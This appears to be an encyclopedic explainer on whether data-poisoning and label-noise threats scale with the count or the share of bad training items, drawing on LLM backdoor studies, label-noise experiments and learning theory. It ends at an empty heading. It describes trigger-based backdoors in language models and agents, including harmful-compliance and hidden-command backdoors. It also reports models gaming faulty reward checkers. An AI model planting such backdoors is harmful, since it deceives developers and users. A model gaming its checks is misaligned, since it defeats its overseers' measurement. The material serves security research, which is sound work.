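# Absolute Counts and Proportions as Measures of Threat in AI Safety

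## What does it mean to measure a threat by count or by proportion?

In many threats to AI systems, a small number of bad items is mixed in with a large number of good ones. The items may be documents in a training set, labels on photographs, ratings from human judges or machines in a network. An analyst can measure such a threat by count, the absolute number of bad items, or by proportion, the number of bad items divided by the total. The choice matters a great deal when the system grows, but it hardly matters when the system's size is fixed, because either figure can then be calculated from the other.

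An attacker may try to corrupt a language model by slipping text into its training data. If the attack needs 0.1% of the training set, the attacker must plant twenty times as much text when the developer makes the set twenty times larger. The extra data gives no protection if the attack needs only a fixed number of documents. It may even help the attacker, since a developer who collects text from more places gives outsiders more places to plant malicious text.

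Researchers have mostly worked with proportions. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier studies of hidden behaviours in models tended to assume an attacker with 5% of the data or less, reasoning that an outsider who altered more would alert the developer. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, mostly allowed their attacker 0.1%, or a billion tokens (words or fragments of words) in every trillion. Apostol Vassilev, in a presentation on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, put the share an attacker needs at roughly 0.001%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, objected to using proportions. They argued that even a small percentage of a large model's training data is an implausible amount of text for an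 attacker to supply, so a percentage budget makes large models look safer than small ones. In their experiments, however, 250 documents were enough across a twentyfold range of model sizes.

### The basic terms

If N is the number of all items and m is the number of bad ones, the count is m and the proportion, or share, is m/N. A collection of 10,000 labelled photographs with 50 wrong labels has m = 50 and a share of 0.5%. Adding another 10,000 photographs with correct labels halves the share but leaves m at 50. These figures alone do not determine whether a model trained on the larger collection makes fewer of the mistakes caused by the 50 wrong labels.

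Clean data are examples that show the behaviour the developer wants. Poisoned data are examples that somebody has deliberately added or altered to change what the model learns. An example that is bad because an annotator made a mistake does not count as poisoned.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In the attack that Souly and colleagues borrowed from Zhang and colleagues, the poisoned documents contain an odd string of characters followed by gibberish. The trained model writes normally unless a prompt contains the string, in which case it produces gibberish. Poisoning does not require a trigger. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to favour one brand of printer over another for any user who asked about printers.

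The attack success rate is the percentage of triggered inputs on which the model shows the attacker's chosen behaviour. If a tester adds the trigger to 200 prompts and gets gibberish 180 times, the rate is 90%. This is a percentage of test prompts, whereas m/N is a proportion of the training data. The rate means little alone, because a model that always wrote gibberish would score 100%. Souly and colleagues therefore also tested some of their models without the trigger and with strings that resembled it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also trained unpoisoned copies of its models, which scored 0.0% on every test of the backdoor.

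It is also easy to overlook the amount of relevant clean data, meaning the clean examples that bear on the same inputs or behaviour as the bad ones. Suppose that the 50 mislabelled photographs in the original 10,000 are all huskies labelled as wolves, and that the collection also has 200 correctly labelled huskies. The bad labels are 0.5% of the whole collection but 20% of the husky pictures. Adding a million photographs of ships would reduce the first figure to about 0.005% but leave the second unchanged.

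### Why larger models pull the two units apart

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web and most of it unchecked. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller datasets. They choose this data more carefully, to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

Until 2022, the number of tokens used in pretraining (N) changed little. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Gopher had 280 billion, yet both learned from about 300 billion tokens. For either model, 0.1% of the data was 300 million tokens, so anyone comparing the two had little reason to care whether a threat was measured by count or by proportion.

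Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find which combination gave the best result for a fixed amount of computation. They found that each doubling of model size should come with a doubling of training tokens. Chinchilla, the model they built to test this, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed the much larger Gopher on the same computing budget, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the figure as a calibration from real training runs rather than a value derived directly from the fitted equations.

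Under the Chinchilla rule, a model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so doubling the model's size doubles its training data. An attacker who needs a fixed share of that data then needs twice as much text, while one who needs a fixed count needs the same text as before, which is now half as large a share.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 12 billion tokens for the smallest model that Souly and colleagues trained (600 million parameters) and 260 billion for the largest (13 billion parameters). Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of 12 billion and 0.00016% of 260 billion. If the poisoned share were instead 0.1% of 260 billion tokens, it would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 such documents. That is roughly 600 times as many as 250, and the difference comes entirely from the choice of unit.

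Current training sets widen the gap further. Developers now train small models far past the Chinchilla ratio because small models are cheap to run afterwards. In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman calculated in *Open-weight models*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, that the ratio of training data to active parameters had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 among models with downloadable weights. Recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, says its V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 670 per active parameter.

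| Training set (N) | 0.1% of N | The same in 1,680-token documents | Share that 250 such documents make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 12 million tokens | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens | 260 million tokens | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 33 trillion tokens | 33 billion tokens | about 19.6 million | 0.0000013% |

The last row is only arithmetic, because the experiments by Souly and colleagues stop at models with 13 billion parameters. Anthropic, an AI developer that took part in the study, wrote that it remains unclear how far the pattern holds for larger models.

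A count also needs a unit. Poisoned data can be counted in documents or tokens, and these counts diverge when documents differ in length. Another option is to count the training steps that include any poisoned data. Each step adjusts the model's parameters once, using one batch of data, and Souly and colleagues found that when they packed many poisoned examples into each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, but they left this question for later work.

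Many published results don't show whether count or proportion is the right measure. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models, from 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. They found that the gibberish attack survived later training when 0.001% of those tokens, or one million, were poisoned. "0.001% is enough" and "a million tokens are enough" describe that finding equally well. But for a 33-trillion-token training set, the first implies 330 million poisoned tokens and the second still implies one million. Experiments would have to vary the number of poisoned tokens and the size of the training set separately to show which is right.

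### Four ways an outcome can depend on bad items

The outcome may follow the share, m/N. If harm sets in at some share p, the attacker needs m = pN items, and growth protects. The overall quality of a model's writing seems to behave roughly like this. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled fraction ε of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage fitted a power law, Cεᵃ, where C and a are constants that they estimated from the runs. The reason a share appears is visible in what training minimises, an average error over all the data:

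(1 − ε) × (error on clean data) + ε × (error on poisoned data)

This expression does not contain N. Halder and colleagues prove that if everything in it varies smoothly and the clean model is at its optimum, small amounts of poison do damage proportional to ε², so doubling the share quadruples the damage. In their experiments, however, the exponents were not whole numbers, and both a and C varied with model size and length of training, so the share alone does not determine the damage.

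In other cases the threat depends only on m, the number of bad items. The threshold is a fixed number, so the share it represents shrinks towards zero as N grows. *SilentCall* (2026) reports an unusually direct test, on backdoors that make an AI agent issue hidden commands to its software tools. The experimenters fine-tuned one model 161 times, with between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 benign ones, and counted a backdoor as installed if the attack success rate reached 90%. The backdoor never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and even 750 failed when they made up 49% of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, which are only about 24% of the data when mixed with the largest benign set. When the experimenters sorted the same runs by share, they found no steady trend. However, the amount of benign data varied only fourfold,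 so the test provides limited evidence about very large datasets.

A backdoor's success may depend on the ratio of poisoned examples to the relevant clean data even when it seems to depend only on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues also planted backdoors during fine-tuning, using three kinds of example: ordinary harmless instructions, harmful questions with the trigger and a compliant answer (the poisoned examples), and harmful questions without the trigger, paired with a refusal. They always included as many refusals as poisoned examples. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, nearly all the added examples were harmless instructions, and success rates hardly changed. This result is equally consistent with success depending on the number of poisoned examples alone or on their ratio to refusals, because that ratio never changed.

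Another of their experiments gives some reason to take the second reading seriously. They trained a model to answer in German whenever it saw the trigger, using 90 poisoned examples in one version and 180 in another. Further training on 50 to 100 examples of the opposite behavior, German questions with English answers, sharply weakened the backdoor. The comparison is loose because these examples came after the poisoned ones instead of being mixed in with them, but their number is of the same order as m and far below N.

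Adding relevant clean data can also strengthen the poison's effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another copy of the model, which had been instructed to answer only in German. Each request for a list included the name Michael. The trained model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists of the same kind, made without the name or the instruction, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. They suggest that the contrast let the model associate German with the name. Adding only unrelated instruction data did not have this effect. Knowing only that clean data was added is therefore not enough to predict whether the poison's effect will grow or shrink.

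Finally, m may matter only relative to a margin, the gap between two possible outcomes that the bad items have to close. The total number of items then matters only if it changes the gap. Suppose 1,000 people vote on which of two chatbots is better, and the result is 520 to 480. Switching 21 votes, or 2.1% of the total, reverses it. If a million people vote and the gap is still 40, 21 switched votes are still enough, but they are now 0.0021% of the total. If the gap instead grows with the electorate to 40,000, reversing the result takes 20,001 switched votes, about 2% of the total, and the threat looks like a proportion again.

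Whether a threat depends on count or proportion has to be established case by case, and the answer is not the same for all wrong labels, poisoned documents, preference ratings, networks of agents and public leaderboards. Even a single training set can show both kinds of dependence at once. Halder and colleagues used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do because they wanted to see general decline instead of one planted behaviour. How much poison a model can tolerate depends on which outcome is being measured.

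### How much is needed, and what it costs to place

The amount of bad material an attack needs can vary independently of the difficulty of getting it into the system, though people often confuse the two. Anthropic argued that attackers were already limited less by the number of examples than by access to data that a developer would use. It reasoned that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned web page could make the page longer. Access can be cheap. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a successful attack, on a budget of 60 US dollars, against image models trained on public web content.

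An attacker may well find it easier to place a thousand documents on open websites than fifty examples in a small fine-tuning set that somebody reads. Zhang and colleagues point out that companies often check their proprietary fine-tuning data by hand, while pretraining sets are too large for anyone to verify fully. However, Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that an attacker might infiltrate them, a route that researchers have studied less than edits to the public web.

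## How much do wrong labels harm a model?

When labels are wrong at random, the harm depends on the proportion of wrong labels rather than their number. A model can learn a yes-or-no distinction better from 100,000 labels with 10,000 wrong than from 1,000 labels with 400 wrong, although the larger set has 25 times as many errors. This doesn't hold when the errors follow a pattern or are concentrated in one small group of examples.

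### Why random errors average out

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) analyses the simplest case, in which each label has the same independent probability η of being wrong. Its example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching every traveller for a while and labelling each one as a smuggler or not. The paper requires η to be below 1/2, because at exactly 1/2 the labels carry no information, and above it they point to the opposite rule.

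Suppose the official tries out a rule that misjudges a fraction d of travellers. It disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or the reverse. The expected rate of disagreement is

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

If a fraction η of the labels are wrong, a perfect rule disagrees with that fraction of them. A rule that misjudges a fraction ε of cases disagrees with a fraction η + ε(1 − 2η). The perfect rule therefore disagrees with fewer labels on average whenever η is below 1/2.

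The official still needs enough examples to detect the gap. Chance variation in a disagreement rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so when the gap halves, the official needs four times as many. If a fraction η of the labels is wrong, the number needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)². Compared with error-free labels, that is about 1.6 times as many examples when 10% of labels are wrong, 6.25 times as many at 30% and 100 times as many at 45%.

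The number of wrong labels affects this calculation only through the error rate, η. A developer who collects ten times as much data at the same error rate gets ten times as many wrong labels and a better model. This assumes that the errors are random; an adversary who chooses them can defeat any learner at much lower error rates.

### Enough clean examples must remain

With ten classes instead of two, the correct label can be in the minority as long as it is more common than each wrong label. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit et al., 2017) tested how far this helps image classifiers tolerate wrong labels. Earlier experiments had usually replaced correct labels with wrong ones, which adds errors and removes good examples at the same time. Rolnick et al. instead kept a fixed set of clean examples and added randomly labelled ones.

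On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the best network tested classified 91% of test images correctly after training on 100 random labels for every clean one. About 11 of every 101 training labels were correct, compared with about 10 if all of them had been random. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 85% with ten random labels per clean one. On the much harder ImageNet, with five random labels per clean one, the network's top five guesses included the correct class 70% of the time.

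These results depended on having plenty of clean data. To reach 90% on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when random ones outnumbered them 10 to 1, and about 10,000 at 50 to 1. The square rule predicts that the whole training set should have to grow about 21-fold, because the correct label's lead over each incorrect label falls from 1/11 to 1/51. It grew about 23-fold, from 22,000 examples to 510,000. The share of wrong labels is therefore not enough to predict whether training will succeed, because a small dataset may have too few clean examples at a noise level where a large one has enough.

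A network can succeed in this way even if it learns the wrong labels. In the arithmetic experiments of *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models quickly memorised their whole training set, including the wrong answers, and improved on new problems only much later.

### Wrong labels that agree with one another

Random errors harm a model less than systematic ones because they point in different directions and partly cancel. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a small language model to choose among named options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. With 2,818 clean examples, it chose correctly 86.9% of the time. Random wrong labels lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points when they made up 10% of the data (too little to distinguish from chance), 3.4 points at 20% and 8.7 points at 40%.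 Khan and Misri then made 20% of the labels systematically wrong by always replacing the correct option with the one the model most easily confused with it. This lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as random errors at the same rate. Each of these drops comes from a single run on synthetic data.

That experiment cannot separate the effect of errors agreeing from the effect of their being plausible. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) provides evidence on the effect of agreement, from labelled examples shown to a model. Pointing all the wrong labels at one rival option lowered performance by 13.2 points more than spreading them out. Deleting the same examples lowered it by 13.1 points less than mislabelling them, since a wrong label removes evidence for the right answer and adds evidence for another.

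Rolnick and colleagues had found much less harm from patterned errors. Their MNIST networks performed almost equally well with random and patterned noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. Dataset size may explain the difference. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit, while Khan and Misri had around 80 examples per option, so errors had less chance to average out.

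It is harder to say what counts as one wrong label when answers are longer. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports fine-tuning a model on about 4,600 worked solutions that all ended in a wrong answer. The model's average accuracy was 63.1%, only 3.2% below that of a model trained on correct solutions. *Shape of Thought* (2025) offers the explanation that a solution with a wrong ending may consist largely of correct steps. Training data in which every final answer is wrong can therefore still be mostly correct when counted by steps.

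Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, varied the share of correct answers from 10% to 90% when fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on specialist questions. They put the turning point at about 50% correct, but they call the effect of 10–25% wrong answers dramatic in one place and insignificant in another. They used 6,000 examples every time, so their results can't distinguish the effect of the number of wrong answers from the effect of their share.

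### Rewards from automatic checkers

Developers often train models on mathematics and programming using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a question, a program labels each one right or wrong, and training makes the answers labeled right more likely. The program can err by accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejecting a correct one (a false negative).

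Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed mathematically that the direction of learning depends on

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

If both rates equal η, J is 1 − 2η, the same factor as in the customs example. The model improves when J is positive, stays the same when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. The paper's analysis implies that as long as J stays above zero, random errors slow training but don't lower the model's final accuracy. Its experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model writing code confirmed that training switches from improving the model to making it worse when J falls below zero.

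Practical training stops long before the theoretical end point, so a slowdown can still reduce accuracy. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 programming problems. In some runs they randomly reversed the marks for all of the model's answers to a problem at once. Average scores stayed within 1 point of clean training when they did this up to 20% of the time, and within about 2 points at 30%, though the margins of error allow larger losses. Reversing the marks of individual answers did more harm, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864 at a rate of 10%.

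In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rejected the idea that such training tolerates bad data. They rechecked a set of mathematics problems whose answers earlier researchers had treated as all wrong, and removed 16.4% of it, mostly because the answers were correct. Models trained on the rest were 8–10% less accurate than models trained on clean data. When they varied the share of wrong answers, the loss in accuracy rose from 1.5% with 10% wrong answers to 9.8% with 100%, and no level in between was harmless. They also corrected human errors in 372 of 600 database questions. Models trained on the uncorrected version were 5.7–12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected one.

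Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the two sides had mostly tested different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so the errors could average out. In their work on mathematics, Zhu and Kang used the same wrong answer each time a problem came up, and took these answers from a model of the same kind as the one in training. The model in training could therefore reproduce these mistakes easily, and it received rewards for them.

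Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Why the Qwen model improved is still disputed. One proposed explanation is that it had already seen the test questions in pretraining, which would make the gain a poor measure of what it learned from the rewards.

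A checker's error rate before training can also be a bad guide, because the model generates its own training examples and may learn to produce the ones that the checker gets wrong. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built deliberate faults into a checker for arithmetic problems:

- One version rejected every correct answer written in English. Nearly all correct answers failed at first, but the models found ways round the rule (one switched to Chinese) and training was only delayed.
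- Another accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write imitation code ending in an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker.
- A third accepted wrong answers close to the true value. When the experimenters narrowed the fault to answers on one side of that value, the initial error rate fell but the trained model came out worse.

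### Errors concentrated on a small group

Suppose that 60 labels in a dataset of 1,000,000 are wrong, a share of 0.006%. If they are scattered at random, then by the square rule they hardly matter. But if all 60 belong to a distinctive group of 100 examples, such as photographs of one rare bird, then 60% of that group's labels are wrong and 1 − 2η is −0.2, so the labels favour the wrong answer. A model that treats the group separately will tend to misclassify it. If the bird is just as rare in the test set, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, which is too small a drop for an ordinary test to detect.

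As with the mislabelled huskies, more photographs of other things would not change the share of wrong labels within the group. But 21 more correctly labelled photographs of the bird would restore a bare majority for the right label.

The example assumes that the model can tell the group apart from everything else. If the rare bird looks much like a common one with the same label, photographs of the common bird are also relevant clean data and may correct the error. Rolnick and colleagues found evidence that resemblance matters. Randomly labelled pictures from a related collection did about half as much harm to a CIFAR-10 classifier as mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, and randomly labelled images of pure static did almost no harm.

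In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) studied attackers who deliberately concentrate wrong labels in one group. They measured the amount of poison relative to the size of that group instead of the whole dataset. In a CIFAR-10 training set of 25,000 images, 126 poisoned examples (about 0.5%) produced a 74% error rate on one group, while accuracy elsewhere stayed similar. In a set of 7,000 photographs of faces, 29 poisoned examples (0.4%) raised the error on one group by 50%.

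Those results are for especially vulnerable groups. In another experiment on the face data, Jagielski and colleagues added half as many poisoned examples as the group had members, then equal numbers, then twice as many. Average accuracy across the ten worst-affected groups fell by 5.4, 8.6 and 14.4 points. Accuracy fell even when wrong labels were a minority, and it fell further as their share grew. The attack works best on a group that the model can separate from the rest of the data, because otherwise the errors spread beyond the group or nearby correct examples counteract them.

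### Flipped labels compared with a backdoor

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared random label flipping with a backdoor on the same data. They used 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from MNIST, and the same numbers from Fashion-MNIST, which shows items of clothing. They trained three standard classifiers: logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which both draw straight boundaries between classes, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Flipping labels lowered accuracy on clean test images by the following numbers of percentage points:

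| Data and classifier | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 2.4 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, support vector machine | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, random forest | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, support vector machine | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The linear classifiers lost accuracy visibly, and logistic regression lost more at each step. The random forest's losses amounted to 4 to 15 of the 2,000 test images, too few to show a trend.

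For the backdoor, Khan and Abusaqer put a small white square on 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images and gave all of these the same label. The attack success rate was between 96.7% and 100% at every poisoning rate. Accuracy on clean images never fell by more than 3.3 points and usually fell by less than 1. Even the lowest rate meant 400 poisoned images, so the experiment does not show how few would be enough, or whether that number would grow with the dataset.

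The two attacks differ in how much clean data counteracts them. When the label on a handwritten 7 is flipped, the model still trains on hundreds of correctly labelled 7s. Almost no clean data counteracts the attacker's label on an image with the white square, because nearly every training image with that square has the same label.

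## How many corrupted points can any learner survive?

The number of corrupted points a learner can tolerate depends on how much of the clean data bears on the answer. The median of a long list of numbers stays reliable until about half of them are corrupted, but a prediction that rests on ten examples in a million can fail once about ten points are corrupted. Theorists have proved several limits of this kind, which hold for every possible learning method.

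### The mean and the median

The eleven whole numbers from 10 to 20 have a mean and a median (the middle value) of 15. If someone replaces the 20 with 1,000,000, the mean rises to about 90,922 and the median stays at 15. Even an attacker who replaces five of the eleven can't push the median outside the original range. Replacing the five lowest numbers with huge ones can raise the median only as far as 20. An attacker who replaces six can make the median any number.

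The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of corrupted data that can move it arbitrarily far. For the median it is 6/11 here, and it approaches 1/2 as the list grows. For the mean it is 1/N, which approaches zero. A longer list doesn't protect the mean, because the attacker can always choose a larger outlier. Systems that average updates from many machines have the same weakness. Limiting the range of values does help. If every number must be a rating from 1 to 5, m false ratings out of N can move the mean by at most 4m/N, so the maximum damage depends on the share of false ratings.

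In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a model of corrupted data in which each point comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − ε and from some arbitrary distribution with probability ε:

observed distribution = (1 − ε) × clean distribution + ε × arbitrary distribution

N does not appear in this model, which is why robust statisticians usually state their guarantees as shares. Suppose ε is 10% and all the bad points lie above the clean ones. The half of the observed data below the median is then entirely clean. Since clean points make up only 90% of the data, the median falls at 50/90, or about the 56th percentile of the clean distribution rather than the 50th. Another million observations from the same mixture would reduce the random error but leave this shift in place.

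Recent theory still treats the corrupted share, ε, as the basic quantity. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) studies how many observations an analyst needs, as a function of ε, to tell which of two distributions produced them. If a slight rise in ε can sharply raise that number, an analyst who doesn't know the exact share may have to collect far more data.

### When an adversary chooses the examples

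A learner can still learn a yes-or-no distinction when random errors affect nearly half of the labels, but it can tolerate far fewer malicious errors. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993) that, for almost every kind of learning problem, no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε if an adversary controls a share ε/(1 + ε) of the examples. An adversary who controls just under 1% of the examples can therefore prevent any learner from guaranteeing an error rate below 1%.

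The reason is that an adversary with this much control can make two different rules look equally good. Suppose two rules agree on everything except one kind of input, which makes up 1% of the clean data. In a set of 1,000,000 examples, the adversary controls 9,901 and the other 990,099 are clean. About 9,901 of the clean examples show the disputed kind of input with its correct label. The adversary uses all of its examples to show the same inputs with the opposite label. The data now look the same whichever rule is true, so every learner has to guess, and a wrong guess means an error rate of 1%.

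Kearns and Li state their limit as a share of all the data, but their adversary needs only as many bad examples as there are clean examples of the disputed kind. If a dataset held 50 such clean examples, 50 bad ones would be enough, however large the rest of the dataset was.

An attacker who wants a learner to fail on only one test case can target the data relevant to that case. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with d coins, each with an unknown bias. Every training example is a toss of a randomly chosen coin, and the learner must predict a new toss of one of the coins. Each coin accounts for about 1/d of the tosses, so an attacker who can alter a share η of all the tosses can alter a share dη of one coin's tosses by targeting only that coin. With 1,000 coins, 0.01% of the dataset is 10% of the data about one coin.

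In the general theory, d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many inputs a class of rules can label independently. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that when some rule in the class fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest error any learner can guarantee is proportional to dη. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that without a perfect rule, the unavoidable extra error is roughly √(dη), which is larger than dη when dη is small. More data does not eliminate this extra error if the poisoned share η stays the same.

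### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed a limit for each individual prediction. Let n be the number of randomly drawn clean examples that the best possible learner needs to get that prediction right with some fixed probability. They conjectured that with a training set of N examples, no learner can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones, up to an unspecified constant factor. The conjecture assumes a strong attacker who knows the clean distribution and can delete examples as well as insert them.

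Intuitively, if N/n of the N examples are poisoned, their share is 1/n, so a random batch of n examples contains one of them on average. When the share is well below 1/n, most batches of that size are clean, so a developer can train a model on each of many batches and take a majority vote of the models' predictions.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for a pure memorisation task. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common items, and knowing one item's label doesn't help predict any other's.

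1. A learner can know an item's label only if the item appears in the training data. A random draw of 1,000 examples includes any given item about 63% of the time, so n is around 1,000.
2. In a training set of 1,000,000 examples, each item appears about 1,000 times.
3. The attacker deletes all 1,000 copies of one item. The remaining data contain no information about its label, and every learner has to guess.

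The lethal dose is therefore about 1,000 examples, or N/n. It equals the number of relevant clean examples in the set.

They also proved two other cases. In one, the learner already sorts inputs perfectly into groups and only has to learn each group's name. The attacker defeats it by swapping two names throughout the data. In the other, each class forms a round cloud of points with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) spread, and the attacker shifts one cloud towards the test point. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) still treats the general claim as a conjecture, and notes that averaging over test cases would extend it to attacks on overall accuracy.

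The limit differs enormously between an easy prediction and a rare one, even in the same training set. Leaving the constant factor aside, the conjecture gives these figures:

| Prediction | Clean examples needed (n) | Limit when N = 1,000,000 | Limit when N = 10,000,000 | Limit as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10% |
| Rare | 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 0.001% |

In this table a larger training set tolerates proportionally more poison, because the added data are assumed to have the same mix as the old. If the developer instead adds nine million examples unrelated to the rare prediction, the relevant examples become a tenth as common, so n rises from 100,000 to 1,000,000 and N/n stays at 10. Under the conjecture, then, the number of poisoned examples a learner can tolerate grows in proportion to the dataset if the relevant clean data grow with it, and otherwise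 stays fixed.

### Poison that grows more slowly than the dataset

*Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) uses the PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework, in which a learner with enough data must be very likely to become accurate on most new inputs from the same distribution. The paper proves that a problem learnable in this sense remains learnable under targeted poisoning as long as the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than N. A fixed count satisfies this condition, and so does a count that grows as √N.

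One proof by Gao and colleagues uses a learner that ignores nearly all the data. If m of the N training examples are poisoned, the learner trains on only √(N/m) examples, chosen at random. With m = 100 and N = 1,000,000, the sample has 100 examples, and the chance that it includes any poison is at most 1%. With N = 100,000,000, the sample has 1,000 examples and the chance is at most 0.1%. So as N grows, the learner trains on more examples and its risk of including a poisoned one falls. This works if the attacker can't foresee which examples the learner will pick. Gao and colleagues used majority voting to deal with attackers who can.

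They also showed that no such guarantee is possible in general when the poisoned share stays constant, however small. In their example, a flat boundary separates two rings of points. The attacker flips the labels in a short arc around the chosen test point and in the mirror-image arc on the other ring, so that a steeply tilted boundary fits the altered data perfectly. Any learner that becomes arbitrarily accurate on clean data will follow the tilted boundary and get the test point wrong. The attacker can do this to almost any point, though each needs its own attack. The proof doesn't cover learners that still make a small error on clean data, so it is compatible with Hanneke and colleagues' guarantee of an error proportional to dη.

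Wang and colleagues present their conjecture as a more exact version of this result, since it puts the dangerous share at about 1/n.

Gao and colleagues proved that a fixed number of corrupted points is harmless for large N, but their guarantee covers test inputs drawn from the clean distribution, where a prompt containing an attacker's trigger string almost never occurs. A model can be accurate on nearly all such inputs and still fail on every input with the trigger. The theorem is therefore compatible with the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor across a twentyfold range of model sizes. Gao and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate kind of attack, because the attacker alters the test input as well as the training data.

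The theorem also shows only that a suitable learning method exists. A developer who trains one model on the whole dataset isn't using the sampling or voting that the proofs depend on. For some simple models, a single poisoned example is provably enough to plant a backdoor.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves that an attacker can make a bad outcome, such as failure on a chosen test input, almost certain by replacing roughly √N of the N training examples. That number grows with the training set, but more slowly than a fixed share would. The replacements can all have correct labels. The attacker must see the whole training set first, and the bad outcome must already have some chance of happening without an attack. That chance can be small, but it must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/N.

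Coin tosses show where √N comes from. In a million fair tosses, the number of heads usually falls within 1,000 of 500,000. Suppose the bad outcome is 501,000 heads or more, which happens about 2% of the time. An attacker can cause it in nearly any sequence by turning over at most 2,000 tails, or 0.2% of the coins. A training set is also a random sample, so an attacker can usually cause a bad outcome that could plausibly have occurred by chance by changing at most a few multiples of √N examples. When N grows a hundredfold, √N grows tenfold, so the attacker needs more examples but a smaller share of the training set.

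This doesn't contradict the guarantee from Gao and colleagues, because a vote among many models can make failure so rare that the attack's condition no longer holds. Randomness in the learner can matter too. Hanneke and colleagues showed that when no rule fits the data perfectly, an attacker who alters about √N examples can drive the error of any deterministic learner close to 100%. Chornomaz and colleagues constructed a randomised learner that avoids this.

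### Guarantees from a majority vote

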